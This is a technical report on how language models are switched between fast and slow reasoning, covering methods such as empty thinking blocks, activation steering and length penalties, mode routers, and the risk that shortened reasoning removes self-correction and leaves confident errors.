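# Switching language models between fast and slow reasoning, and the risk of confident errors when self-correction is cut

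## What fast and slow reasoning mean in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the network computes each one from all the text before it. The model can answer a question immediately, or it can first write out its reasoning, sometimes over thousands of tokens. Developers call the first method fast and the second slow, and they increasingly let software, or the model itself, choose between them for each question. Many questions don't need written reasoning, and skipping it saves time and money. But skipping it may also remove the steps in which the model catches its own mistakes.

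### Two kinds of thinking, or one

The terms "fast" and "slow" come from dual-process theory in psychology, which holds that people reach judgements in two ways, one quick and effortless, the other slow and laborious. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) gives the example of half of $100, which an educated adult can name in a split second; long division takes more time and effort.

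The distinction between fast and slow reasoning is ancient, but its modern form dates to the psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans in the 1970s. In Wason's card task, people decide which two of four cards they must turn over to test an if-then rule, and most pick the cards the rule mentions instead of the logically correct ones. Wason and Evans attributed this to automatic processes outside awareness (Türkoğlu and Demir, 2026, *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*). Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 (fast) and System 2 (slow) in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized them.

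The standard example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The first answer that comes to mind is ten cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs five cents. On the usual account, people who get this right stop to check their first hunch.

Psychologists' main doubt is whether there are two separate systems. The attributes that textbooks list for each (quick, unconscious, automatic and biased for one, their opposites for the other) don't reliably occur together. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend the theory, dropped the labels "System 1" and "System 2" because these suggest two distinct places in the brain. They still distinguished two types of process, but by whether they depend on working memory,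 the small store in which people hold things in mind while they think, as slow thinking does and quick thinking doesn't. They reduced speed to a typical correlate.

Critics go further and argue for a single process that people use to different degrees. *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, an article on the field's terminology, cites a brain-imaging experiment in which the same networks were active whether people judged emotional faces intuitively or deliberately. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* found that people who do well on puzzles like the bat and ball differ from those who do badly in degree rather than in kind. That study was correlational, though, and most of its conclusions about process came from exploratory analysis after the fact.

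Deliberation corrects some answers, but many correct answers don't need it. Experimenters have asked people for a rushed first answer and then let them think for as long as they liked. De Neys reports that those who ended up right had often been right at first. In one of the largest studies of this kind, limiting deliberation cut accuracy on a wide range of classic puzzles from 62% to 52%. These findings don't settle the matter, but they should temper the popular account of fast and slow thinking.

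### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Language models' behaviour does resemble human fast and slow thinking. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, often gave the ten-cent answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. In an early study, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave ten generations of OpenAI models a set of such tasks. According to a research summary from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the models answered quickly by default, but they could also work in steps and avoid errors that came from answering quickly.

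A language model usually produces both quick and slow answers with the same network and the same parameters, and does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. The difference is how many tokens it writes before the answer. Each token becomes part of the text from which the network computes the next, so writing more gives it more steps of calculation and somewhere to keep intermediate results. This text is the closest thing a language model has to working memory. Halimeh and colleagues call the parallel with human fast and slow thinking "functional rather than mechanistic", which seems right.

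Developers often switch between fast and slow reasoning with one line in a request, which sets the effort level, or how much the model reasons. In Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* guide, the scale runs from "max", where the company's Claude models always reason and have no limit on depth, down to "low", where they skip reasoning on simple tasks. OpenAI's sample code for its current GPT-6.2 Astra likewise includes an effort setting, which is set to low.

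Some systems, however, do use separate models or modules. *Fast, Slow, and Tool-augmented Thinking for LLMs* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used a router to send each conversation to one of several models. Some researchers have also built separate fast and slow modules that pass internal signals to each other. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared such a design with a single network that had the same budget for those signals, and the single network narrowed the performance gap and sometimes closed it. This result gives no reason to think that slow reasoning needs a separate module, though it doesn't refute two-part designs.

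Papers also define System 1 and System 2 differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts every text-generating language model under System 2, because all of them write token by token, and reserves System 1 for specialised classifiers that return a decision in 10 to 70 milliseconds. Halimeh and colleagues count the same language model as System 1 when its reasoning is off and System 2 when it's on high. In this report, "fast mode" means that a language model answers with little or no working, and "slow mode" means that it answers after extended working, in which it may explore, check and go back. "Skip mode" is in between, with the model skipping steps that look redundant and taking the shortest remaining route to the answer.

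In recent Claude models, "the model decides when and how much to think", according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking. It qualifies Halimeh and colleagues' claim that language models don't shift between modes by themselves as humans do, since training and configuration fix how much they reason. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can't turn adaptive thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2, but they can in the smaller Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below.

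The analogy is most harmful when it leads people to assume that slow reasoning is correct. Evans lists that belief among the fallacies about human thinking, and it is also wrong for language models. Halimeh and colleagues ran 3,600 simulated shoppers, built on six models from three companies, through an online grocery store, with reasoning either off or set to high. Some versions of the store had a preselected product, and some showed a message about what other people bought. With high reasoning, the shoppers were less influenced by the preselected product but more influenced by the social message.

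### What the working is, and what it costs

The text in which a model works through a problem before its final answer is usually called a chain of thought. At first users had to ask for it, and a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" improved results on complex tasks. Developers then began training models to write a long chain of thought without being asked, and language models with this training are called reasoning models. Hosting companies now sort these models by how much control customers have over the reasoning. Together AI, for instance, lists some that always reason, some with an on-off switch and some with adjustable effort.

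*Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a minor mistake early in a chain of thought grows with each step until it makes the answer wrong. Early training taught models to reason in one direction only, so they did not go back and fix errors. Later training added reflection, passages in which the model re-examines what it has written. Self-correction is reflection that turns a wrong step or answer into a right one without outside help.

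Customers pay for reasoning text even when they can't see it. OpenAI hides it from customers who use its models through software, but its *Reasoning models* guide states that the tokens still take up room in the context window (the stretch of text a model can handle at once) and are still billed. Anthropic's *Migration guide* likewise counts Claude's thinking as output even when the customer never receives the text. In a worked example on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model uses 3,000 tokens for reasoning and 300 for the answer, and the customer pays for about 3,300. At the $10 per million output tokens that another thread, *How much does reasoning cost?*, gives for the older GPT-5, that comes to 3.3 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for the answer alone. Over ten million answers, the difference is $300,000. The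 delay also grows with the number of tokens, because the model writes them one after another and the reader has to wait for it to finish.

### A slip with its repair, and without

Here is an invented example. A hall has 18 rows of 24 seats, and 37 of the seats are broken. How many people can sit down? A model in slow mode might write:

> 18 × 20 = 360 and 18 × 4 = 62, so the hall has 360 + 62 = 422 seats. Without the 37 broken ones, that leaves 422 − 37 = 385. To check, 18 equal rows must give a multiple of 18, but 422 falls between two consecutive multiples, 414 and 432, so it can't be right. 18 × 4 is 72, not 62. The hall therefore has 360 + 72 = 432 seats, and 432 − 37 = 395 people can sit down.

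Now suppose that something stops the working as soon as a plausible result appears:

> 18 × 20 = 360 and 18 × 4 = 62, so the hall has 360 + 62 = 422 seats. Without the 37 broken ones, 422 − 37 = 385. Answer: 385 people can sit down.

The cut removes more than half of the working, including the correction. Both answers have the same flat tone, so a customer who sees only the last line, as is normal when the company hides the rest, can't tell which one was checked.

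If the model had multiplied correctly at the start, the same cut would have left the answer correct and halved the bill. Longer reasoning can also introduce errors, because a model that has reached 395 and keeps checking may wrongly decide it made a mistake and change its answer. Correcting an error in the reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since Chen and colleagues note that a model's reasoning sometimes reaches one conclusion while its final answer gives another. An invented trace can't show how often each of these happens, so that has to be measured.

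### The question, and the work it sets

Underthinking is stopping before the point where more reasoning would have helped, as in the second trace. Overthinking is continuing past that point, which wastes tokens and, as Jia and colleagues warn, can add spurious steps that mislead the final answer. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80 in every 100 are correct. A model that gets only 60 right is overconfident. The controller is the rule or model that chooses the mode. An out-of-distribution problem is one unlike those on which developers trained or tuned the model or its controller, such as a tax law question given to a controller tuned on school arithmetic.

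The first question is whether shortening a model's reasoning removes corrections it would otherwise have made. If it does, the second is whether the model signals the higher risk of error. This can be measured by checking whether its stated confidence falls along with its accuracy, or whether it asks for more time or declines to answer. A fast mode that makes more errors is tolerable for many uses if it signals them, because a person or a slower model can take over the doubtful cases. It is much less tolerable if it gives wrong answers with full confidence.

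De Neys points to an old puzzle in the theory of human reasoning. If slow thinking is supposed to step in whenever it would disagree with a quick answer, a person has to work out the slow answer first to notice the disagreement, and by then the effort is already spent. A controller that switches a language model between fast and slow modes has the same problem. The surest test of a fast answer is to run slow mode, which defeats the purpose, so many controllers rely on a sign that takes less compute to check, such as the model's confidence. Jia and colleagues note that an overconfident model can misguide that choice. The controller would then skip slow mode on some problems where it would have prevented an error.

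To build a system that switches between fast and slow reasoning, developers first create the modes through training, prompts or settings. They then need a rule for choosing which mode to use on each problem. They may also want a rule for changing course midway, either by ending the chain of thought before the model would have (early exit) or by trying a faster mode first and retrying in a slower one if the answer fails a check (escalation).

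The next step is measurement, which is also where anyone judging a finished system can start. The basic test is to run the same problems with long and short reasoning, then count the answers that only the long run got right and those that only the long run got wrong. Confidence needs to be compared with accuracy separately in each mode, since an average over both can hide overconfidence in the fast mode. These tests then have to be repeated on unfamiliar problems, including some that have no answer, where the model should abstain by declining or saying that the question can't be answered. Finally, someone must choose the default effort level and keep monitoring the model in use, where there is rarely a correct answer to compare with.

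## Building the fast, skip and slow modes

Developers can give one network several modes by changing the text it receives, adjusting its internal activations while it writes, or training it. The effort ranges from adding a line of text to doing a training run. Some methods mainly remove the second-guessing and keep the ordinary steps of working through a problem, while others leave only the answer. Papers call both results "fast", which makes their accuracy figures hard to compare.

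### Prompts, tags and empty thinking blocks

A reasoning model normally writes its chain of thought between an opening and a closing marker, then gives the answer. A developer can supply the closing marker in advance, leaving the thinking block empty, so that the model starts directly on the answer. The developer needs control over the template that wraps each request, but doesn't need to train the model.

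Accuracy usually falls, because the model learned to answer after long reasoning and now has to answer without it. *OThink-R1* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on two open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model's output fell from 719 tokens to 258, and its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 77.5%. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 56.6%. The 14B model's accuracy fell by between two and five points on the same tests.

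Developers can instead train a model for the empty block. Tencent did this with its open model Hunyuan-A13B. As the Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) explains, the training examples for both modes share one format, and the thinking block holds step-by-step reasoning in the slow examples and nothing in the fast ones. Users pick a mode with a control tag in the prompt, a slash followed by "think" or "no_think". Without a tag, the model uses slow mode. Tencent's own scores, in per cent, show how much the choice matters on different kinds of task:

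| Test | Subject | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Hard competition maths | 87.3 | 30.6 |
| MATH | Easier competition maths | 94.3 | 85.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 63.9 | 27.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 84.7 | 36.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| BFCL v3 | Calling software tools | 78.3 | 65.9 |
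| ComplexFuncBench | Calling software tools | 61.2 | 74.0 |

Slow mode scores far higher than fast mode when an answer depends on many steps in sequence, but almost the same on following instructions. Results on tool use are mixed, with fast mode ahead on two of Tencent's four tests. These are total scores, so they can't show whether slow mode did better by catching mistakes or by writing out steps that fast mode left out.

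Prompts can also create modes in a model with no thinking block at all. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *DynamicMind*, wrote three templates for ordinary language models. The fast template asks for an intuitive, effortless answer. The normal one contains only the task instructions. The slow one tells the model to break the problem into small units, support each step and then look for errors in them. (A small router model, which they trained separately, picks the template.)

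With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the fast template cut the output on maths problems to about 10 tokens and accuracy to 15.1%. The normal template reached 65.1% with 377 tokens, and the slow one 66.1% with 646. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse on maths with the slow template than with the normal one (81.6% against 82.2%), so the explicit instruction to verify did not help there. On commonsense questions, the slow template added more than six points for both models. A likely reason is that the normal template produced only about 10 tokens on those questions, so only the slow one got the models to write out any working. On maths, they already did so by default.

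Li and colleagues' fast mode is therefore much stricter than Tencent's. It removes almost everything before the answer, whereas Tencent's empty thinking block doesn't limit what the model can write in the answer.

### The opening word

Some reasoning models have a fast mode that nobody deliberately built. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, looked at how DeepSeek's 7B model began its chains of thought on a set of 500 maths problems. The 100 shortest responses, which averaged 263 tokens, typically opened with "To" or "First". The 100 longest averaged over 24,000 tokens and opened with "Okay" or "Alright".

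That could have been a side effect of difficulty, since easy problems might lead to both brisk openings and short answers. To test this, Lin and colleagues added the word "To" directly after the marker that opens the thinking, changed nothing else, and ran four benchmarks in maths, science and programming. Output became 5.4 times shorter in the 7B model and 3.3 times shorter in a 32B one.

The forced opening also reduced accuracy substantially. The 7B model kept 60% of its original accuracy and the 32B model 68%. The 7B model had averaged 60% across the four benchmarks, so its average fell to roughly 36%. Lin and colleagues present this as good enough for simple or routine requests. They may be right, but their benchmarks contain few such requests.

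They describe the short responses as direct and linear, and the normal ones as full of planning and repeated checking. They don't know why one word has this effect. A plausible guess is that the first word sets the style for the rest of the response, because textbook solutions start with phrases like "To find the area, ..." and rarely include corrections or rechecking.

A related method bans words that signal deliberation while the model writes. In *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), this shortened output by about 18% and lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 74.1% on questions that include images.

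### Steering the activations

Forcing the opening word is all or nothing, and Lin and colleagues wanted more gradual control. They looked for it in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Their method finds a direction in those numbers that separates slow reasoning from fast, then shifts the numbers along it.

To find the direction, they had the model itself generate a fast and a slow response to each of 7,500 maths problems and kept about 6,000 pairs in which both answers were correct. They used only the first two reasoning steps of each fast response and an opening stretch of about the same length from the slow one. Whole responses would also have differed in other ways, such as how close the text was to its end, and might have taught the system to stop early instead of reasoning more tersely.

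They then ran both openings through the model, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each, and subtracted one from the other. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the line along which a set of points varies most, reduced thousands of these differences to a single direction, v, for each layer. During generation, the system changes the hidden state h at every token:

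h ← h + α·v

A positive α makes the reasoning faster and a negative α makes it slower, without changing the model's weights. Lin and colleagues applied the adjustment only in later layers (19 to 27 of 28 in the 7B model), where fast and slow reasoning were easiest to tell apart.

Gentle steering, at α = 4, lowered average accuracy across the four benchmarks by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points in the four models tested and shortened answers by roughly 600 to 1,700 tokens. At α = 16, the losses varied much more between models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B lost 3.4 points, while DeepSeek's 32B model lost 24.9, with its accuracy on AIME 2024 dropping from 69.2% to 21.7%. The same α therefore affects models differently, and anyone using this method would have to calibrate it for each one.

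Steering toward slower reasoning, at α = −4, raised average accuracy by one to two points in all four models. Adding "Wait" to a finished response, a cruder way to get more checking, produced almost no gain and often a small loss.

Lin and colleagues also compared fast steering with cutting the reasoning off at the same length and making the model answer. Steering scored 8 to 11 points higher on average, so a short but complete argument works better than a long one cut off partway.

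Steering still affects checking. Validation and backtracking became more common as α became more negative, so raising α presumably makes them less common. The steering direction comes from the openings of solutions that all ended correctly, and nothing in them distinguishes a needless check from one that would have prevented a wrong answer.

An extension varies the strength within a single response. It slows the model down when the early layers' predictions differ unusually sharply from the final layer's, which Lin and colleagues treat as a sign of difficulty. Across four models and four benchmarks, the extension gained 1.3 points with 8.6% fewer tokens.

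### Training on shortened reasoning

Steering and prompting use behaviors a model already has, while training can create new ones. The first work on skip mode, in 2024, used training.

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) taught small models to solve problems in a stated number of steps, then asked for solutions one or two steps shorter. They kept the shorter solutions that reached the right answer, trained the models again on these and the full solutions, and repeated the cycle five times. On an invented form of algebra with unfamiliar symbols, the share of one-step-shorter solutions that were correct rose from 8% at first to more than 90% by the end.

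The final models used fewer steps on most tests without being told to. Their accuracy held up, and sometimes improved, on problems longer than those in training. Llama 2 7B rose from 42.0% to 51.8% on the longest sequences of compass turns. On the longest additions it rose from 0% to 4.8%, so it still got most of them wrong. All three were toy tasks with a known list of steps, and the model could do the steps it skipped without writing them out. Liu and colleagues filtered solutions by the final answer, and the original solutions contained no mistakes and corrections that skipping could remove.

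In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) extended a similar idea to get fast and slow modes from one small network. They worked mainly with mazes, where a standard search algorithm records every square it considers and the estimated cost of each. During training they randomly shortened that record. Sometimes they dropped only the entries for squares the algorithm had finished with. Sometimes they also dropped the costs, or the costs and 30% of the remaining entries, and sometimes they dropped the whole record. One control token at the start then determined whether the model wrote out a search or went straight to the path.

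Fast mode found a shortest path in at least one of 64 attempts on 80% of the largest mazes, compared with 30% for a network trained only on solutions. Training on written searches seems to have improved the answers even when the model wrote no search. Slow mode reached 97.6%, compared with 93.3% for a network trained on complete search records, and its searches were a little over half as long. Without a control token, the model selected the mode itself and used slow mode more often in mazes with more walls.

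In slow mode the model writes out its search, but it still failed on many mazes unlike those it was trained on. Su and colleagues trained one version on mazes with walls in 30% to 50% of the squares. It solved nearly every new maze in that range, but only 72% of mazes with 60% walls and none with 10% or 20%, which a person would find easier.

The method also carried over poorly to language. Su and colleagues randomly dropped steps from written maths solutions and gained about a point or two. When Zhang and colleagues tried random dropping on DeepSeek's 14B model, its answers to the science questions grew from 522 tokens to 1,688, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. They argue that random deletion removes critical content along with the padding.

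### Letting a judge decide what is redundant

With OThink-R1, Zhang and colleagues aimed to remove only the unnecessary reasoning. They gave the same training questions to a DeepSeek reasoning model and to an ordinary Qwen model that answers without long reasoning. More than ten senior researchers then read 100 chains of thought from questions that only the reasoning model got right, to see what the reasoning had contributed. They identified three useful habits: picking out the key words, avoiding misreadings of the question, and making sure to use every given fact.

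The researchers also read 100 chains from questions that only the ordinary model got right, where reasoning had apparently done harm. From these they drew up the list of redundant habits:

- looking for other solutions after finding a correct one
- validating every intermediate step again and again
- worrying about assumptions that the question gives no reason to consider

In one of their examples, the model had to work out how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. It found the answer, 5 hours, but wrote 1,416 tokens, many of them recaps of checks it had already made.

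OpenAI's GPT-4o then used these two lists to sort the remaining chains of thought. Where both models had answered correctly and GPT-4o judged the reasoning redundant, Zhang and colleagues kept only the answer. They left everything else intact. They fine-tuned the reasoning model on the mixture, with a penalty for drifting too far from either the original reasoning model or the ordinary one. Without the part of the penalty that kept it close to the reasoning model, the 14B version's answers to the science questions grew from 421 tokens to 10,599.

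On GSM8K, the 7B model used fewer tokens (488, down from 719) and scored slightly higher (86.7%, up from 86.1%). The 14B model improved on the science and commonsense questions, but on GSM8K it used more tokens (791, up from 657) and scored 1.4 points lower.

There are two reasons to doubt that the deletions alone shortened the models' answers. First, the models seldom used the fast mode they had learned. The judge's verdicts removed the reasoning from about 75% of the 7B model's OpenBookQA training examples, yet the model skipped its reasoning on only 6.4% of the test questions. Second, a 7B version trained on the same questions without deletions wrote even shorter answers to GSM8K (432 tokens), with nearly the same accuracy. On maths, at least, much of the reduction seems to have come from fine-tuning itself.

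When Zhang and colleagues skipped the judge and deleted the reasoning wherever both models answered correctly, the 7B model's GSM8K score fell to 84.2%, so a correct final answer isn't enough to show that the reasoning was unnecessary.

The judge labels a check redundant after the fact, when it can see whether the step being checked was right. A model in the middle of a problem doesn't know that yet, so if fine-tuning teaches it that repeated checking is padding, it may stop checking right and wrong steps alike. The deleted reasoning also came only from questions that the ordinary model could answer without it, where checks probably had the fewest errors to find.

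### Training effort levels

Commercial models now tend to offer several levels of reasoning effort instead of an on/off switch. Raschka (2026) reports in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, came in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings.

Raschka's account of how reasoning models learn helps explain what such a scale might do. In DeepSeek's published recipe for its R1 model, the developer rewards the model for a correct final answer in the right format and ignores the chain of thought. The model learns to write explanations, backtrack and correct itself without being taught to, because responses that do so earn the reward more often.

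A length penalty changes that trade-off. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.05. A 400-token check then loses 0.02 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points. No check can do that on a problem the model already gets right 99% of the time, but a decent check easily can on one it gets right half the time. Training with this penalty removes self-correction where it seldom helped on the training problems. Whether the model still corrects itself on harder problems depends on how well it can recognize that they are harder.

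Zhang and colleagues describe several variants in their review of this work. Some developers simply penalize length. Others train the model to match a user-specified length, or show it pairs of correct responses and reward the shorter one. Zhang and colleagues warn that shortening responses too much lowers accuracy on complex tasks, while shortening them too little leaves unnecessary reasoning on simple ones.

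It is unclear how far this applies to the leading commercial models. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were said to adapt their reasoning, but that outsiders couldn't study the mechanism. Tencent's report is more open and describes two modes created by training examples, with no intermediate levels. Customers of a closed model have to test its "low" and "high" settings to find out what they do.

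### Checking that a mode does what its name says

An empty thinking block or a short output does not reliably show that a model in fast mode has skipped reasoning, because the model can reason in the answer instead or fit a decisive calculation into one line.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested this on six models: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They used two sets of yes/no questions, two of multiple-choice questions and two of open-ended maths problems, and compared six settings:

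1. thinking on
2. thinking off
3. thinking off, with the instruction "Think step by step"
4. thinking off, with a short lead-in allowed but no explanation
5. thinking off, with an instruction to answer directly without any reasoning
6. thinking off, with the response already begun for the model as "The answer is" and an open box to fill in

The researchers separated the final answer in each response from any other text. They measured how often a response contained only the answer, how closely any other text related to the question, and how often that text included a step of inference, such as a calculation or ruling out an option. GPT-5.5 checked for inference without being told which model or setting had produced the text. Five people labelled a sample of 600 responses and agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8% of the time on whether there was any inference.

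With thinking off and no further instruction, the models still reasoned visibly in 5% of responses to yes/no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of responses to open-ended ones. The instruction to answer directly cut these figures to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. About three quarters of all the responses came from the two smaller Qwen models, so the pooled figures are weighted towards them. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, also reasoned in 99.9% of its open-ended responses with thinking off.

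Part of this must be due to the questions themselves, since a yes/no question about a passage needs less calculation than a maths problem. To separate the effect of a question's form from that of its content, Lei and colleagues rewrote the same maths questions in different forms for Qwen3-32B, with thinking off. When the questions were multiple choice, 87% of the responses contained visible inference. When the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, the share fell to 37% and accuracy hardly changed. When the question gave no candidate answer, the share was 90%, and accuracy fell from 78% to 53%.

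Models that did stop reasoning became less accurate on the open-ended problems. Among the five models whose thinking switches off completely (Gemini's lowest setting is only "minimal"), the instruction to answer directly raised the share of bare answers from near zero to about 40% and lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy on yes/no questions barely changed.

Starting the response for the model reduced accuracy far more. Average accuracy on open-ended problems dropped from 83.8% with thinking off to 32.8%, though Lei and colleagues could test this on only four models. They scored the first answer in each response, and in 17% of the open-ended responses a later answer differed from the first, though some of these differences may have been only in wording. When made to answer first, some models did the working afterwards, and software that reads only the first answer would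 miss any correction.

These results change how to read a fast-mode score. Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B scored 85.4% on MATH with an empty thinking block, far above the 15% and 22% that Li and colleagues got on maths from their fast prompt. The comparison is loose because the models and problems differ. But if Hunyuan-A13B behaves like the models in *Thinking Inertia*, its fast mode still writes out a solution and mainly skips the exploring and checking that would have come before it.

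Someone testing a mode should therefore count the tokens in the whole response and read a sample of responses for signs of reasoning, doing both separately for each kind of question the system will face. They should also check the prompt, because an old instruction to think step by step often brought the reasoning back even with thinking off. On a closed model, they should check the bill too. Lei and colleagues measured only visible text, and they caution that a model may show only an answer while hidden reasoning continues, which would save the customer little.

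The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Access needed | Training needed | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a quick answer | Ordinary use | None | All working, if the model complies |
| Empty thinking block | Control of the template | None | The long chain of thought, though working may reappear in the answer |
| Control tag | Ordinary use, once the developer has built it in | Examples in both styles | The same, usually at less cost in accuracy |
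| Forced opening word | Control of the first word of the thinking | None | Much of the planning and verification |
| Steering | The model's weights and activations | None for the model, but thousands of paired solutions to find the direction | Wordiness at low strength, and probably checking and backtracking at high strength |
| Step-skipping or random dropping | Weights and step-by-step solutions | Fine-tuning, or training from scratch | Intermediate steps, either at random or where a shorter solution still came out right |
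| Pruning by a judge | Weights, an ordinary model for comparison and a judge model | Fine-tuning | Whole chains of thought that look like repeated checks, extra solutions or needless worries |
| Length penalty or target | Weights and problems with checkable answers | Reinforcement learning | Whatever seldom paid for its length on the training problems |
| Effort setting on a closed model | Ordinary use | None for the customer | Unknown until the customer tests it |

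## Choosing a mode for each problem

Once a model has fast and slow modes, a controller has to pick one for each problem. The choice comes down to cost and benefit. Slow mode is worth using when

V × (p_slow − p_fast) > C

Here V is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, p_slow and p_fast are the chances that each mode gets this problem right, and C is the extra cost of slow mode.

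Suppose a company uses a model to answer billing questions, and each right answer saves 50 cents of staff time compared with a wrong one. Slow mode adds 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 cents at $10 per million. If slow mode raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90%, it saves 5 cents on average, so it is worth using. If it raises the chance from 95% to 98%, it saves 1.5 cents, half of what the extra tokens cost. Slow mode breaks even when it raises accuracy by six percentage points.

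Counting the user's waiting time can change which mode is worth using. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) values that time at the mean US wage of $33.54 an hour. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, slow mode's extra 3,000 tokens take half a minute, which costs 28 cents at that wage. If a mistake costs 50 cents, slow mode would then need to raise accuracy by 62 percentage points to pay for itself, though less if mistakes cost more. In the long tasks Sun and colleagues tested, waiting made up 58% to 98% of the total cost, assuming the user does nothing else while waiting.

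The rule for choosing a mode depends on the difference in accuracy between fast and slow reasoning, which isn't the same as how hard the problem is. If both modes get a problem right 5% of the time, the problem is very hard, but slow mode uses more compute without improving accuracy.

The controller has no measurement of either chance for a new problem. It can estimate them from the question before the model starts, which developers call routing, or it can start with a fast mode and rely on escalation.

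### Guessing from the question

In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) built a router that adds almost no computation. As a language model reads a question, it stores some intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The router is a small classifier that turns these stored results into a difficulty score from 0 to 100. If the score is above a threshold, the model reasons at length.

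To train the router, they took 7,500 maths problems and had a model answer each one twice, once with an empty thinking block and once with full reasoning. They then labelled the problems by which answers were right:

| Outcome | Problems | Share | Difficulty label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modes right | 3,753 | 50.0% | 0 or 25, depending on length |
| Only slow mode right | 860 | 11.5% | 75 |
| Neither mode right | 2,887 | 38.5% | 100 |

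On these counts, a model that always used fast mode would solve 50.0% of the problems, and one that always used slow mode would solve 61.5%. A perfect router would also solve 61.5%, but it would use slow mode for only 860 problems, or 11.5%. If a router sent any of those 860 to fast mode, the model would give a wrong answer that slow mode would have prevented. The share of correct routing choices is a poor measure of a router, because one that never chose slow mode would choose correctly for 88.5% of the problems and still send all 860 to the wrong mode.

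The labels have no class for problems that only fast mode solves. In one place, Xing and colleagues describe the two easiest labels as "both correct", but their labelling rule uses only the fast answer. Any problem that fast mode solved but slow mode got wrong would therefore be among the 3,753, so 61.5% is an upper limit. Each label also depends on a single answer per mode, so slow mode may have been right by chance on some of the 860.

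A more serious flaw is that the labels give the highest score to problems that neither mode solves. An operator who raises the threshold to save money will therefore tend to remove slow mode from the 860 problems where it helps before removing it from the 2,887 where it doesn't.

One way to judge a router is to compare it with choosing modes at random, with slow mode picked just often enough to use the same number of tokens. On a set of 500 maths problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 56.8% in fast mode with 616 tokens per answer and 61.0% in slow mode with 4,150. The router, in the best of three configurations, scored 60.4% with 3,963 tokens. Randomly choosing slow mode 95% of the time would have used the same number of tokens and scored about 60.8%. With a 14B DeepSeek model, the router scored 57.8% and random choice would have scored 57.6%. On these problems, the router seems to have been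 no better than chance at identifying which ones needed slow mode.

DynamicMind's router, which picks one of three prompts, did better on some questions. To get training labels, Li and colleagues ran each question ten times in each mode, divided the accuracy by the average number of tokens, and labelled the question with the mode that had the highest ratio. This method differs from the decision rule above and can give very different answers. If fast mode is right once in ten attempts using an average of 7 tokens, and slow mode is right every time using an average of 400, their ratios are 0.014 and 0.0025, so the question is labelled "fast". Li and colleagues also dropped questions on which the model's accuracy was below 80% in every mode, so the router was never trained on the kind of problem that makes up 38.5% of Xing and colleagues' set.

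Even so, with Qwen2.5 7B the router scored 79.4% on commonsense questions using 52 tokens. The normal prompt scored 74.1% with 11 tokens, and the slow prompt scored 80.8% with 369. Choosing randomly between those two prompts, with the same average number of tokens as the router, would have scored about 75%. The questions came from eight test sets, so the router may have learned which sets need written reasoning, which would still be useful. With Llama 3.1 8B, the router scored slightly worse than the normal prompt (63.9% against 64.4%) and used more than three times as many tokens.

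A router also has to fit its model. When Li and colleagues swapped the Llama and Qwen routers, average accuracy fell by 1.7 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. This drop is expected under the decision rule, because the gain from slow mode depends on the model as well as the question.

In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) give a reason why routing is so hard. A router has only the question, while a method that decides midway through a chain of thought can also use what the model has written so far. They took methods designed to stop reasoning midway and applied them before any reasoning had begun, using DeepSeek models of three sizes.

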